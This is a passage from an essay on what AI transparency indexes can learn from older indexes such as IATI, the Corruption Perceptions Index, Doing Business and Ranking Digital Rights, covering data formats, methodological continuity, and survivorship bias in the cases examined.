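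AI has no full equivalent of IATI, the aid agencies' common data format. Because agencies use the same headings, the charity can test data on more than a million projects with software. The European Union's template for training data is a start, but it covers one subject and allows vague answers. Even a good format for AI would need frequent additions. An aid project in 2026 still has a budget, a location and results, as it did in 2012, whereas the AI indexes had no questions about agents until companies began to sell them.

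A fixed starting point is also harder to choose for an AI index because its subject keeps changing. Transparency International could freeze its scale in 2012 because bribery and abuse of office mean roughly the same thing today. If the Stanford team had frozen its list in 2023, it would now be measuring a shrinking share of what companies do. Doing Business had the opposite problem, because its staff kept broadening the questions but still published the ranks as if they formed one series. An AI index can avoid both problems by openly ending an outdated series and starting another beside it. Each AI publisher has produced only three or four editions so far, so it would lose far less history than Transparency International did.

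The rated organizations differ as well. Aid agencies spend public money and many have formal commitments to openness, while AI companies have competitors who may profit from what they disclose. Publish What You Fund persuaded Spain's aid agency to raise its score by 57.7 points, the largest gain in the index's history, but these differences make that weak evidence of what an index could get from Meta or xAI. Ranking Digital Rights is a better guide. In its 2025 edition, it found some large platforms retreating from transparency after a decade of scoring.

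Five cases can't establish which features make an index last. People remember these five because they became influential, and an index that stopped after two editions may have left only a dead link. Some forgotten indexes may also have had stable questions, regular publication dates and several funders. Without records of them, nobody can say how often an index with those features fails.

The cases also aren't fully separate, because V-Dem's ratings are among the sources for the Corruption Perceptions Index and so help to keep it going. A stable method may be as much a result of survival as a reason for it, since a publisher with secure funding can keep its staff, archive its evidence and leave its questions unchanged. A fairer test would follow every index launched in the early 2010s, including those that ended. Foundations' grant records would be a good place to look for the missing ones,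 because they list projects whose websites have disappeared.
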